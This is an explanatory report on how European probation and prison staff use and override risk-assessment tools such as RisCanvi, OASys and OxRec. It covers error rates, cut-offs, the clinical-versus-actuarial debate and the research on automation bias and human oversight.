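# Professional override and staff reliance on risk scores in European probation and prisons

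## How a risk score becomes an official risk level

Probation services supervise people who are serving a sentence in the community or have left prison on conditions, and they advise courts on sentencing. Prison services decide how securely to hold a prisoner, which programmes to offer and when to allow leave. Both need to estimate what a person might do next, and for most of the twentieth century staff relied on experience alone to do this. HM Inspectorate of Probation for England and Wales dates statistical scales to the 1970s. Later tools added circumstances that can change, such as housing, work and drinking. The inspectorate reads the research as showing that structured tools predict reoffending better than unstructured judgement, even for most offences that are rare and very harmful.

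A risk tool is a fixed set of questions and rules that yields a score or level for the risk of a stated outcome, such as violent reoffending. The score is the number the tool computes. The risk level is the band (low, medium, high) recorded on the person's file. Staff influence both, because they choose the answers to the tool's questions and often make the final decision on the level.

### From the interview to the decision

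An assessor starts with an interview and records. In Catalonia, professionals are supposed to interview each inmate every six months, or sooner if the prison sees a reason, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined more than 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons and found that the gaps were longer for most inmates and that complete records were reliably present only near the end of the sentence. In England and Wales, the assessor may also have witness statements, the judge's sentencing comments, police reports of domestic call-outs and notes from the prison wing. His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) tells staff in its *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020, revised in 2026) to check what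 people say about themselves against other sources. The assessor therefore already has to choose at this stage whom to phone and whose account to believe.

The assessor then codes the answers. Some, such as age at conviction and the length of the criminal record, come straight from the file and leave almost no room for judgement. HMPPS calls these static factors because nobody can deliberately change them during a sentence. Dynamic factors can change and are harder to code. For example, the assessor may have to judge whether a man has trouble controlling his temper or whether his drinking is a problem. HMPPS accepts that assessors may rate the same person differently. An answer of "don't know" can also count towards the score. In one formula of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, a question mark for drug dependence adds the same 3 points as a yes, according to Dribia Data Research's *Informe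 Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the tool.

Software then computes the score and compares it with one or more cut-offs. Staff have no part in this step and usually no view of it. When the auditors at Dribia Data Research read the RisCanvi code, they found one cut-off at 0.97 where the documentation had 3.20, and a psychologist filling in the form would have had no way to spot that. (The Dutch version of another tool, the OxRec, has had a fault of its own.)

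Services set their cut-offs at very different points. In HMPPS's formula for serious reoffending within two years, "high" starts at 3 per cent, nearly twice the average of about 1.6 per cent on its community caseload in June 2023. In its formula for violent reoffending of all kinds, "high" starts at 60 per cent. In the Netherlands, "high" for violent reoffending starts at 30 per cent, according to the probation organisations' entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*. A man with a 40 per cent chance of violent reoffending would therefore be rated medium by HMPPS and high in the Netherlands, though the two tools may not count the same offences as violent.

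A member of staff then records a risk level. AlgorithmWatch reports that about 750 people work with RisCanvi every day and that around 100 of them are "validators", who check whether their colleagues' answers fit the resulting level. In England, the team at court usually enters a level on the probation case record straight after sentencing, which can be before anyone has done the full analysis. If nobody has prepared a pre-sentence report, the fuller assessment that probation staff write for the judge, the *Annex E Interim Guidance* (2026) treats that level as only "indicative".

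Other people then use the level to make decisions. When a prisoner asks for parole, Catalan judges consider the staff's evaluations, which draw on the RisCanvi level. The prisons also use the level when they change the conditions of a sentence or design a rehabilitation programme. Dutch probation officers attach the OxRec result to the advice they send to the suspect, the prosecutor and the judge. In England and Wales, the level determines how much supervision and monitoring a person gets, and it can affect whether staff assess him again. According to the Prison Reform Trust's *Offender Management and Sentence Planning* (2018, updated in 2026), a prisoner with ten months or less to serve normally gets no initial assessment in prison unless a move to open conditions requires one, but a high rating for serious harm puts him in a different group.

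### Three designs

Services differ in the stage at which they let staff disagree with a risk tool. One option is that a formula produces the risk level and staff can override it. An override is an open, recorded decision to replace the tool's risk level with a different one.

RisCanvi follows this design. Catalan prisons have used it since 2009. It rates the risk of five outcomes: self-harm, violence inside prison, breaking the terms of the sentence (for instance while on leave), general reoffending and violent reoffending. The 10-question screening version rates risk as high or low, and the 43-question complete version rates it as high, medium or low. As of 2022, RisCanvi affected the cases of roughly 7,713 people, according to an audit by the group Eticas cited in Euronews (2024).

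In OASys, the Offender Assessment System of England and Wales, staff cannot overrule the score, but they set the official risk level by judgement. OASys dates from 2001 and is mainly a long structured assessment of a person's needs and risks, from accommodation to attitudes. The answers feed several formulas, including the Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor (CSRP), which estimates the chance of a seriously harmful offence, leading to a criminal sanction, within two years. The assessor then assigns a separate risk of serious harm (RoSH) rating, from low to very high, following four steps set out by HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS). The assessor starts from the score, weighs the risk and protective factors in the individual case, considers how soon harm might happen, and assigns the level with a written rationale.

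HMPPS uses a made-up case, Mr X, to show how a risk rating can differ from a score. His CSRP score is in the medium band. Since his sentence he has been in frequent fights in prison, and staff have found a makeshift weapon hidden in his cell. The prison dealt with the weapon without police involvement, so there is no conviction to count towards his score. The assessor concludes that serious offending "could happen at any time", which is HMPPS's definition of high risk. The CSRP score stays medium, and the high rating does not override it.

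In the remaining design, structured professional judgement, staff rate a set list of factors and then decide the risk level without a formula. The Spousal Assault Risk Assessment, which probation staff use in domestic abuse cases, works this way.

The OxRec is harder to classify. On its own it is an actuarial assessment, meaning that it predicts with a fixed statistical or points formula. Researchers at Oxford University developed it on Swedish data, and it converts answers to 13 weighted multiple-choice questions into percentage probabilities of general and violent reoffending within one and two years. But Dutch probation officers use it as one component of a structured professional judgement. They investigate the case, fill in the OxRec, compare its estimate with their own view and then decide, explaining where they depart from it (Algorithm Register). In practice this is close to the English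 arrangement, except that HMPPS wants its staff to begin from the score, whereas Dutch officers are supposed to do the broad investigation before they see it.

### Two ways to change one prisoner's level

RisCanvi's screening formula for violence inside prison uses only five factors and can be calculated by hand. Dribia Data Research lists the points for each. Being sentenced, rather than awaiting trial, subtracts 3 points. A history of violence, behaviour problems in prison, and problems with drugs or alcohol each add 3, and a lack of money adds 2. The cut-off for high risk is 5. A team of experts chose these weights in 2010, and the cut-offs date from a revision in 2011. They may have changed since the audit, because the Catalan newspaper Ara has reported that the justice department was working on a new calibration, expected in 2025.

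A sentenced man with a history of violence and a lack of money scores −3 + 3 + 2 = 2, which is below 5, so he is low risk.

Suppose his assessor learns that he drank heavily before his arrest, and she has to decide whether this amounts to an alcohol problem. If she answers yes, he gains 3 points, reaches the cut-off of 5 and is rated high risk. A high result on any of the screening scales leads to the full 43-question assessment. She could instead leave the answer as no and override the result. The level on file then becomes high while the score stays at 2, so anyone who opens the record can see that a member of staff disagreed with the formula.

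The first route leaves no such trace. The record shows a score of 5 and a matching level of high, whatever her reason for answering yes. If she answered yes because she thinks he has a drink problem, that is simply assessment. If she had already decided that he was dangerous and went looking for 3 points, it is input adjustment, which means choosing or wording the answers so that the tool produces the level the assessor thinks is right.

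The answers staff enter can also change the score in the other two systems. A probation officer in England cannot type in a new CSRP score, but the score changes with her answers to the dynamic questions. The OxRec score likewise depends on its 13 answers.

The formula is also rather coarse. A sentenced man needs any three of the four risk answers to reach 5, while a man awaiting trial needs only two. If the prisoner in the example had still been awaiting trial, the same answers would have made him high risk.

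### How often the level is wrong

To test this formula, the auditors looked at whether each assessment preceded a violent incident in the following six months. The usual summary figure is the AUC, the "area under the curve". In this setting it is the chance that a randomly chosen prisoner who had an incident ranked above a randomly chosen one who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The screening formula got 0.76, which is respectable for a risk tool. (OASys gets about 0.75, by the auditors' comparison.)

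However, the AUC measures only the ranking and does not depend on the cut-off, so a prison governor cannot use it to work out how many prisoners will be given the wrong risk level. That number depends on the error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of a group that has the outcome. Here the base rate was about 11 per cent, calculated from the audit's other figures. A false positive is a prisoner whom the tool rated high risk but who had no incident, and a false negative is one whom it rated low risk but who did have one. The table applies the audit's error rates to 1,000 screening assessments.

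| Tool's level | Incident within six months | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 31 | 62 (false positives) | 93 |
| Low | 79 (false negatives) | 828 | 907 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is 7 per cent (62 out of 890), and the false negative rate is 72 per cent (79 out of 110). Overall, the tool is right in about 86 per cent of cases, while rating every prisoner low would be right in 89 per cent. The tool is still useful, because about a third of the prisoners it marks as high go on to have an incident, three times the base rate. Some of the 62 false positives may also be cases where staff acted on the high level and prevented an incident. Dribia Data Research raises this possibility in connection with self-harm.

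Lowering the cut-off makes the tool miss fewer violent cases but wrongly flag more of the others. On the complete version of the scale, if only "high" counts as a prediction of violence, the tool misses 44 per cent of the cases with an incident and wrongly flags 21 per cent of the rest. If "medium" also counts, it misses 18 per cent and wrongly flags 46 per cent. The scores and the AUC are the same in both calculations. The auditors advise against setting cut-offs on algorithmic grounds alone, because the right cut-off depends on what staff do with the result. This advice seems correct to both methodologists and managers only if someone has decided how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one assault.

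Reoffending after release shows the same pattern. Singh and Castillo checked RisCanvi's predictions for 1,881 people who left Catalan prisons in 2019, of whom 29 per cent reoffended and returned to prison within five years. The predictions were correct for 71.5 per cent of them, barely better than predicting that nobody would return, and the tool failed to identify 84.3 per cent of those who did.

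### What an agreement rate can hide

The agreement rate is the share of assessments in which the final level equals the tool's level. A very high rate, such as Catalonia's, naturally raises suspicion of automation bias but cannot confirm it. Automation bias means following a computer's output when other available information should have led to a different judgement, and the agreement rate does not measure what else the staff knew or whether it should have changed their minds.

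Some of the agreement between staff and the tool would occur by chance. If staff ignored the tool and rated 93 of the 1,000 assessments in the table "high" at random, they would still match the tool's level about 83 per cent of the time, because both would rate nearly everyone low risk. Real staff have read the same file that the score is based on, so they should agree with the tool more often than that, even without deferring to it. For example, a Dutch probation officer who has already settled on "medium" before seeing that the OxRec result is also "medium" has agreed with the tool without relying on it.

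Input adjustment also raises the recorded agreement rate. The assessor who looked for 3 points seriously disagreed with the formula, but the database records her as agreeing.

A low rate of agreement between scores and official levels doesn't prove that staff are thinking independently. They might accept every score without reading it except in cases of sexual violence, where they always raise the level by one because they fear press coverage. For OASys, it is also unclear what agreement would mean. The CSRP score and the RoSH rating measure different things, so Mr X's medium on one and high on the other could both be right.

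Researchers need a different kind of evidence to find out whether staff rely too much on a tool. They need either cases in which the score was wrong and staff had the information to see that, or a record of what each assessor thought before seeing the score.

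## Three views of who should have the last word

Some psychologists and statisticians think the risk score should almost always stand when an assessor disagrees with it. Many services, and the psychologists who developed structured professional judgement, think trained staff should decide. Some legal scholars and critics of government algorithms doubt that a right to overrule the score changes much, because they expect overworked staff to approve whatever the computer produces.

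### The case for letting the score stand

This view goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl and his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl called a prediction clinical if a person makes it by thinking about the evidence, and mechanical if a fixed procedure turns the evidence into an answer. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a man will reoffend on parole. He also assumed that the person and the formula have the same facts. A formula can even use a psychiatrist's impressions, as long as somebody records them in a countable form. Meehl thought people were often good at noticing things but poor at combining what they noticed.

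The oldest study he found was about parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Prison psychiatrists had made their own predictions, and Recht gives the figures for two of them. Burgess's count was right in 51 per cent of the cases where it predicted a parole violation, against 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists, and in 86 per cent of the cases where it predicted success, against 85 and 80 per cent. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives a slightly different account of the same study, in which the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting successes and much worse at predicting failures.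 It adds that the psychiatrists left many cases undecided, whereas the count produced a prediction for every man.

William Grove and four colleagues later collected 136 studies of this kind, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy and parole violation. In Grove and Meehl's summary, the formula clearly did better in 64 studies, people clearly did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied. "Clearly" meant an effect size of at least 0.1, which is about the gap between being right 50 and 60 per cent of the time. In most studies, the people had all the information the formula used and more. Their experience and training made little difference.

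The statistical method's average advantage is modest. It was about 10 per cent in Grove's review, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. A 2006 review of 67 studies by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found an advantage of 13 per cent, and 17 per cent for violent or criminal behaviour. Recht reports that of 48 comparisons in that review, 52 per cent favoured the statistical method, 38 per cent were about even and 10 per cent favoured people. Grove and Meehl count a tie as a win for the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a US veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

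Much of the research on offending is old and weak, however. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that two thirds of the studies in existing reviews dated from the 1980s or earlier, and that 89 per cent had serious methodological limitations. Many used a stand-in for someone's judgement of risk, such as a legal or administrative decision, but a board may refuse parole for reasons unrelated to risk. A later meta-analysis, *Are Risk Assessment Tools More Accurate than Unstructured Judgments* (2025), included only direct comparisons, which left 31 studies and 45,673 judgements. The tools' total scores still predicted both violent offending and offending of any kind significantly better than unstructured judgement did. Meehl's finding therefore seems to hold for staff who work without any structure.

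Recht argues that the result follows almost automatically from how researchers score predictions. Suppose that 100 prisoners give identical answers to every question and that 30 of them will reoffend. The answers don't distinguish those 30 from the rest, so the most accurate rule is to predict "no reoffending" for everyone, which is right 70 times. Now suppose an assessor predicts that 20 prisoners who worry her will reoffend. If her worries are unrelated to reoffending, about 6 of the 20 will reoffend, and the number of correct predictions falls to about 62. To improve on the rule, she has to be right about more than half of her exceptions.

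The same holds for predictions in the form of a probability. Researchers often grade these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, where reoffending counts as 1 and not reoffending as 0. If a share q of the group reoffends and the assessor predicts p for each member, the score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

A lower value is better, and the value is lowest when p = q. The best forecast for each of the 100 prisoners is therefore 30 per cent. An assessor who gives the polite ones 20 per cent and the surly ones 40 per cent will do worse, unless the polite ones reoffend noticeably less often.

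A defender of the formula can accept the objection that a missed assault is much worse than a false alarm, and lower the cut-off. If a service considers a miss four times as bad, it should flag everyone whose risk is above 20 per cent, which would include all 100 of these prisoners. But that wouldn't justify trusting the assessor's choice of 20 of them.

### Broken legs, real and imagined

Meehl knew that a person sometimes has a fact that the formula lacks. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84 per cent. Psychologists call such a rare, decisive fact a "broken leg". A prison equivalent might be a stroke that leaves a man bedridden and almost certainly unable to assault an officer,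 whatever his record.

Grove and Meehl accept that such facts may together affect a good number of cases, because each kind is rare but there are many kinds. But they argue that people see far more broken legs than there are. They reason that when the person and the formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, they are equally accurate, so if people were usually right when they departed from the formula, they would be more accurate overall. The studies in the reviews show that they are not, so the departures must tend to be wrong.

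People keep overriding risk scores partly because they remember when they were right and forget when they were wrong. An officer who raised a man's risk level shortly before he attacked someone will probably remember it for the rest of her career. She may never find out which of the other men whose levels she raised would have been harmless, especially if they stayed locked up.

The original broken leg is also unusually good evidence, because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast does not walk to the cinema. By contrast, a psychologist who believes that a prisoner has changed for the better since his father died could be wrong both about the change and about how much such a change reduces reoffending. Both doubts apply to nearly everything that staff might cite against a score.

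The inference from the reviews has a gap, which Grove and Meehl partly concede. People often disagree with a formula without any special fact in mind. They give the same facts different weights, or weights that vary from case to case. These errors could be hiding a smaller set of exceptions that people get right, in which case a ban on exceptions would make predictions worse. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had looked into this. They advised clinicians to depart from the formula occasionally, in clear-cut cases, and to set a high threshold for doing so.

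Another reason for caution is that the reviews compare a person's prediction with a formula's, whereas an officer considering an override usually has the score in front of her. Only studies of real overrides can show whether officers keep most of the score's accuracy and depart from it only where they have good grounds.

### The case for trained staff

HMPPS and the Dutch probation organisations hold this view in practice, since both leave the final judgement to staff. Among researchers, its main defenders are the psychologists who developed structured professional judgement in the 1990s. Kevin Douglas and Christopher Webster, for example, worked on the HCR-20, a guide to 20 historical, clinical and risk-management factors for violence. These psychologists accept most of Meehl's criticisms of unaided judgement, but they think judgement improves a great deal when assessors must consider a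 fixed list of factors supported by research.

They have some evidence for this. *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* found that assessors' final ratings predicted violence after release from hospital and improved on the prediction from the HCR-20's numerical total alone. Palo Alto University also cites Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies, which found final ratings about as accurate as actuarial tools. In the 44 samples that allowed a direct comparison, neither approach was clearly better.

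These results are good evidence against the claim that human judgement always makes predictions worse. They are weaker evidence for giving every probation officer the last word, because officers may have less training and less time per case than the assessors in these studies. Some scepticism about all such results is also warranted because, according to Palo Alto University, studies of either kind of tool by its own designers report about twice the predictive validity that independent studies do.

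If accuracy is roughly equal, the argument depends on what a formula leaves out. HM Inspectorate of Probation notes that most actuarial approaches do not indicate the nature, severity or imminence of reoffending, or the risk after treatment. Two men may each have a 40 per cent chance of reoffending, one by shoplifting and the other by attacking his former partner. A service can write a formula for serious offences, as HMPPS did with the CSRP, but it still produces only a probability over two years. The officer who has to protect the former partner wants to know what might trigger an attack, whether it could happen this month and what would prevent it.

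Defenders of judgement also argue that a group's rate does not settle one person's case. The psychologist Gordon Allport made this point in 1942, in a passage that Recht quotes. Allport wrote that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because he is either certain to reoffend or certain not to. This version of the argument fails. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine being forced to play Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers, one holding a single bullet and the other five. The odds matter to that choice even though the player will pull the trigger only once.

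A better version starts from the fact that everyone belongs to many groups. Grove and Meehl use the example of Meehl's own chance of dying within a year, which depends on whether the actuary counts him as a white man of 75, as one with a damaged heart valve, or as one who also walks five miles a day. Each figure is correct for its group, and there is no exact rule for choosing the group. Rates may also differ between populations. *Rates of Violence in Patients Classified as High Risk* points out that both actuarial tools and structured judgement are useful only if people with similar ratings are violent at similar rates everywhere. Research on sexual offending suggests that these rates vary. This is a concern for Dutch staff, whose OxRec tool is based on Swedish data.

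High ratings are often wrong, too. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 24,827 people, summarised by Palo Alto University, only 41 per cent of those whom violence tools rated high-risk went on to commit a violent offence. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and Scientific Evidence* (2023) notes that too many false positives discredited psychiatrists' assessments of dangerousness in the 1970s and 1980s. It argues that simply calling modern tools more accurate is too optimistic.

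None of this shows that the officer knows better. Her sense of what such men do also comes from a group, the men she has supervised, which is much smaller than the group used to build the formula.

Staff sometimes know about events more recent than the answers behind a score, such as the discovery of the weapon in Mr X's cell. A supporter of the formula would reply that extra information improves people's predictions less than they expect. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors predicted students' college grades using test results, interview notes, an eight-page personal record and a meeting with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as a two-variable equation did, and men's grades less well. But the counsellors' extra information was mostly background, whereas the weapon was a new event. It seems reasonable to treat the two differently, and to answer the assessment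 questions again before overriding the score.

The remaining argument for giving staff the last word is accountability. Somebody has to explain to a prisoner, a victim or a judge why a man is being allowed home for the weekend, and has to answer for it if he does not come back. Recht accepts Meehl's statistics but sides with staff. He argues that a person subject to a decision cares more about his own case than about the average, and that officials often consider benefits that no formula includes. This is a good argument for human control over the decision, but a much weaker one for changing the risk estimate, since an officer can accept that the risk is 30 per cent and still think that the prisoner's weekend with his daughter is worth it.

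### Sign-off as a formality

In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026), a legal scholar at Madrid's Universidad Rey Juan Carlos, thinks that much of this debate describes an official who does not exist. European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which he argues presupposes someone with the time to review each file, the skill to interpret probabilities and enough backing from superiors to contradict an expensive computer system. Spanish public bodies, he writes, are short of money and staff, and their employees are under pressure to process cases quickly.

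Blame makes the problem worse, because an employee who departs from the system has to justify herself in writing and is solely responsible if the prisoner then commits a crime on leave. If she follows the system and it is wrong, everyone treats the outcome as a fault in the protocol or as ordinary statistical error. Agreeing is therefore the safe choice for her, whatever she thinks of the case. This is called defensive practice, which means choosing the decision that is easiest to justify if something goes wrong rather than the one that best fits the case. Her signature then gives the computer's result legal force and leaves her liable for a decision she hardly made. In his view, judges face the same temptation when they rule on release.

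His remedy is a "reserve of humanity", meaning that some decisions must always leave room for human deliberation. He also wants services to protect employees who disagree with a system for good reasons, and to give them time and training.

The incentives he describes are plausible, but he offers little data on whether staff respond to them. He analyses laws, audits and other scholars' work, and did not observe or interview staff. He writes that workers accept 70 to 90 per cent of algorithmic recommendations, citing a company's blog post about complying with the EU's AI Act. His best figure comes from VioGén, the system Spanish police use to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. According to a 2022 audit by Eticas, officers changed only about 5 per cent of its risk levels. But they could only raise a level, so the figure leaves out every case in which an officer would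 have lowered it. They also had to write an extra report for each change. Like any agreement rate, the figure does not show how many of the other 95 per cent the officers should have changed.

For RisCanvi he gives no override rate. He relies on the error rates in Dribia Data Research's audit, which measure how often the tool is wrong, not how staff responded. These errors also fit poorly with his objection that deference to RisCanvi keeps prisoners from leave and parole. In most of the cases he lists, the tool rated a person's risk too low, so staff who deferred to it would have been too lenient.

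*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American scholar Ben Green, surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms and finds that they assume people can provide it. Green concludes from earlier research that people mostly cannot, because they struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and often follow bad advice or override good advice. He argues that oversight rules may therefore do harm by reassuring the public about a faulty tool and letting the agency and the vendor blame the person using it.

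Martínez Cristóbal wants to strengthen the individual employee, whereas Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and give the public a chance to review and reject the plan. Green's claim about policies rests on documents he read systematically. His claim about people depends on experiments and field studies from many settings, and it is unclear how well their findings apply to a European probation officer who has known a man for two years.

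### Where the views part

Supporters of the formula expect staff to override scores too often wherever they are free to. Martínez Cristóbal expects staff to override them hardly ever. On the structured-judgement view, overrides should be fairly uncommon and should cluster in cases with information the form does not cover. Override rates can therefore be evidence against some of these expectations, particularly if a service also knows the reasons staff gave.

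It matters more whether staff notice a wrong score. The case for human judgement depends on their doing so, and if Green is right, they will often fail to. Even a strict follower of Meehl has reason to care, because Meehl's argument is about sound formulas, and somebody still has to catch a programming fault or a mistyped cut-off.

By the arithmetic above, staff overrides of a yes-or-no prediction improve accuracy only if they are right more than half the time. For sexual offending, *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* (2026) cites a large meta-analysis in which clinical adjustment of actuarial scores tended to make them less accurate. If staff hardly ever change a score, their changes cannot do much to improve or worsen prediction overall, and the quality of the tool matters far more.

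Martínez Cristóbal expects fear of blame to make staff follow the score. That fear could also lead them to raise low scores, because a killing by someone rated low would bring worse headlines than a high rating given to someone who would never have killed.

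## England and Wales: what staff can change in OASys and how often they do

Staff in England and Wales cannot overrule an OASys score, so those who disagree with it must reflect that in the answers they enter or in the RoSH rating. Assessors can also depart from the default when deciding whether a case needs a full risk analysis and which team should supervise the person. The most detailed counts of these departures date from 2008 and appear in Moore (2015), *A compendium of research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System (OASys)*.

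Staff use OASys so often that small habits add up. They complete more than 1,300 assessments a day, according to *UK*, a 2025 article by the civil liberties group Statewatch. The figure comes from the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025), a reply that lists 9,420 completed assessments for one week in January 2025 and 476,474 for the previous twelve months, both roughly 1,300 a day. Statewatch writes of 1,300 people, but one person may have several assessments during a sentence.

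### What is fixed and what is open

| Result | What produces it | What staff can change |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual reoffending score | A formula using static factors | Only factual errors |
| Violent and serious reoffending scores | A formula using static factors and, in the extended version, answers about current problems | The answers |
| Whether to do a full RoSH analysis | Screening questions | Staff can add an analysis or, with a manager's approval, put one off |
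| RoSH rating | Staff judgement, starting from the scores | The rating, with written reasons |
| Type of supervising team | The score, the RoSH rating and some legal categories | Staff can send a case to the higher-risk team, but cannot keep out one with a score of 6.9 per cent or more |

Assessors can influence some scores more than others. The sexual reoffending predictor, which HMPPS uses only for men, has no dynamic version, so an assessor's view of a man's temper or attitudes does not affect it. The predictors for violent and serious reoffending each have a brief version, which uses only static factors, and an extended version, which also uses the assessor's answers on dynamic factors. For a man with a sexual conviction, the CSRP combines a serious violence score with two sexual reoffending scores, and the assessor can influence only the violence score. The computer also lowers the violence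 score for each month he spends in the community without a new conviction or a return to custody, up to 36 months, regardless of the assessor's view of his progress.

The RoSH rating then affects decisions that have no override of their own. Moore explains, for example, that under the four-tier framework probation areas used in 2008, only people with a low RoSH rating could be in the lowest tier of supervision. An assessor who raised the rating of someone in that tier from low to medium therefore moved them out of it without overriding the tier itself. According to Statewatch, OASys scores also inform decisions about the type of prison.

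### When the assessor disagrees with the score

At the first of HMPPS's four steps, staff have several scores to start from. They should give priority to those that predict harm, but these can differ. For example, a man with a long record of common assault and criminal damage may score low for serious reoffending and high for violent reoffending of all kinds. HMPPS regards both scores as valid, so the assessor has to decide which one applies to the danger she is worried about.

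HMPPS also identifies situations in which the CSRP is a poor guide. It does not predict child neglect or extremist offences, and it leaves out foreign convictions that the British authorities do not know about. It can also be too low when a plea bargain has reduced a serious charge, in which case staff can consult the broader violence score instead.

At the second step, the assessor weighs the risk and protective factors in the case and can easily count some of them twice. The extended CSRP already includes alcohol misuse, so an assessor who raises the rating because a man drinks is partly counting his drinking again. HMPPS does not expect staff to understand the mathematics, but it wants them to be clear about what the score leaves out. In its example of Mr X, the prisoner with the hidden weapon, the assessor acknowledges that the CSRP already covers many of his problems and bases the higher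 rating on the weapon and his part in disputes over drug dealing.

At the third step, on timing, she also considers how exposed potential victims are to the danger.

At the fourth step, the assessor may depart from the score in either direction and by any amount. To rate someone low, she must be broadly satisfied that the relevant scores are low, or have a clear reason to think they overestimate the risk. To rate someone high or very high, she needs scores that are at least high, or a clear reason to think they underestimate the risk. Either kind of reason can justify a medium rating. She must also consider the evidence against her conclusion and explain why she gave it less weight. HMPPS describes deciding between medium and high as one of the biggest challenges and suggests discussing it with colleagues or a line manager, but the RoSH guidance does not require anyone's approval to depart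 from the score.

CSRP scores and RoSH ratings share labels that mean different things, so comparing the labels is an unreliable way to measure how often staff disagree with the score. A CSRP score counts as "very high" if the predicted chance of a proven serious offence within two years is at least 6.9 per cent. A very high RoSH rating means that serious harm is imminent and more likely than not. An assessor who gives a high RoSH rating to a man at the bottom of the very high CSRP band hasn't obviously disagreed with his score. If she copied the label across, she would be claiming a much higher risk than the score indicates.

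HMPPS discourages staff from overriding the scores in one type of case, domestic abuse. It warns that overrides in these cases usually make predictions of reoffending less accurate, and attributes this to practitioners giving the same information different weights. In another of its worked examples, Mr Z has many convictions for assaulting a partner and a CSRP score in the high band. His assessor argues that the score may be too low because so many police call-outs led to no conviction, but she rates him high, the same band as his score.

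The remaining example is Mr Y, who committed murder in his early twenties. Six years after his release he has steady work as a carpenter and a stable relationship, and his assessor rates him low risk, citing a low violence score. HMPPS's examples therefore include one rating above the score's band but none clearly below the score, although staff are allowed to go below it. In January 2026 HMPPS also removed a passage about not inflating risk levels because of anxiety or access to resources. The change log gives no reason. The passage suggests that somebody at HMPPS thought staff were inflating levels.

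### The overrides that leave a record

OASys has had two formal overrides, which change how much assessment a person gets, not their score. Before rating anyone, staff answer screening questions about past offences and worrying behaviour, and a yes normally means they must complete a full analysis of the risk of serious harm. In the version Moore studied, staff could tick one box to request the full analysis for some other reason and another to exempt a person who would otherwise need it. A senior practitioner had to countersign every exemption.

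Moore, Philip Howard and Wendy Smith-Yau counted both boxes in 125,690 assessments from the second half of 2008. Staff ticked the request box in 16 per cent of assessments in Bedfordshire and Surrey and up to 56 per cent in North Wales, but it was the only reason for a full analysis in just 2 per cent of cases. In about half of the cases where staff ticked it, they wrote about an offence or some form of violence, which the earlier questions had probably already covered.

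Exemptions made more difference, because they removed an analysis that the screening had required. Staff in Hampshire used them in 2 per cent of assessments and staff in Humberside in 26 per cent. Moore considered the Humberside figure higher than expected, given that exemptions needed evidence and a countersignature. About 5 per cent of exemptions, and 16 per cent in Northamptonshire, were unnecessary because no earlier answer had required an analysis. Some assessors were presumably ticking the box out of habit, and countersigners did not stop them.

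An area's exemption rate is a poor guide to how severely it rated people. Lincolnshire and Sussex both rated far fewer people high or very high risk than Moore's statistical model predicted, but Lincolnshire exempted 20 per cent of cases and Sussex 3 per cent.

HMPPS's *Case Allocation* (2014), an instruction reissued in February 2026, still contains a milder exemption. A manager has to confirm that the person does not appear to be a high risk, and staff then complete the analysis after sentence, whereas the 2008 exemption let them skip it.

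A more consequential rule in the same instruction decides which team supervises each person. It dates from when the National Probation Service kept the most dangerous people and Community Rehabilitation Companies supervised most of the others. A single Probation Service replaced both in June 2021, but HMPPS still sorts cases by the old criteria, partly because its computer systems depend on them. A case goes to the higher-risk team if it has a score of 6.9 per cent or more or a high RoSH rating. Staff can therefore use their judgement to add a case to that team's list but not to remove one.

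Adding a case to the higher-risk team becomes harder as the score falls. If the score is between 3 and 6.89 per cent, the case can go to the team if the rating is high. Below 3 per cent, the assessor has to set out exceptional circumstances and get a manager's approval. The circumstances could be that the formula does not cover the type of danger, such as child neglect, that missing criminal records have made the score too low, or that there is clear evidence the person is likely to commit a serious offence the formula does cover.

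Mr X's score is in the medium band, which ends just below 3 per cent. If his assessor had rated him high when the court team was allocating his case, she would have had to show exceptional circumstances and involve a manager. HMPPS thus presents his high rating as a model in one document and treats such ratings as exceptional in another. The two positions are compatible, but a busy assessor may notice that reaching the same conclusion takes more work when the score is low.

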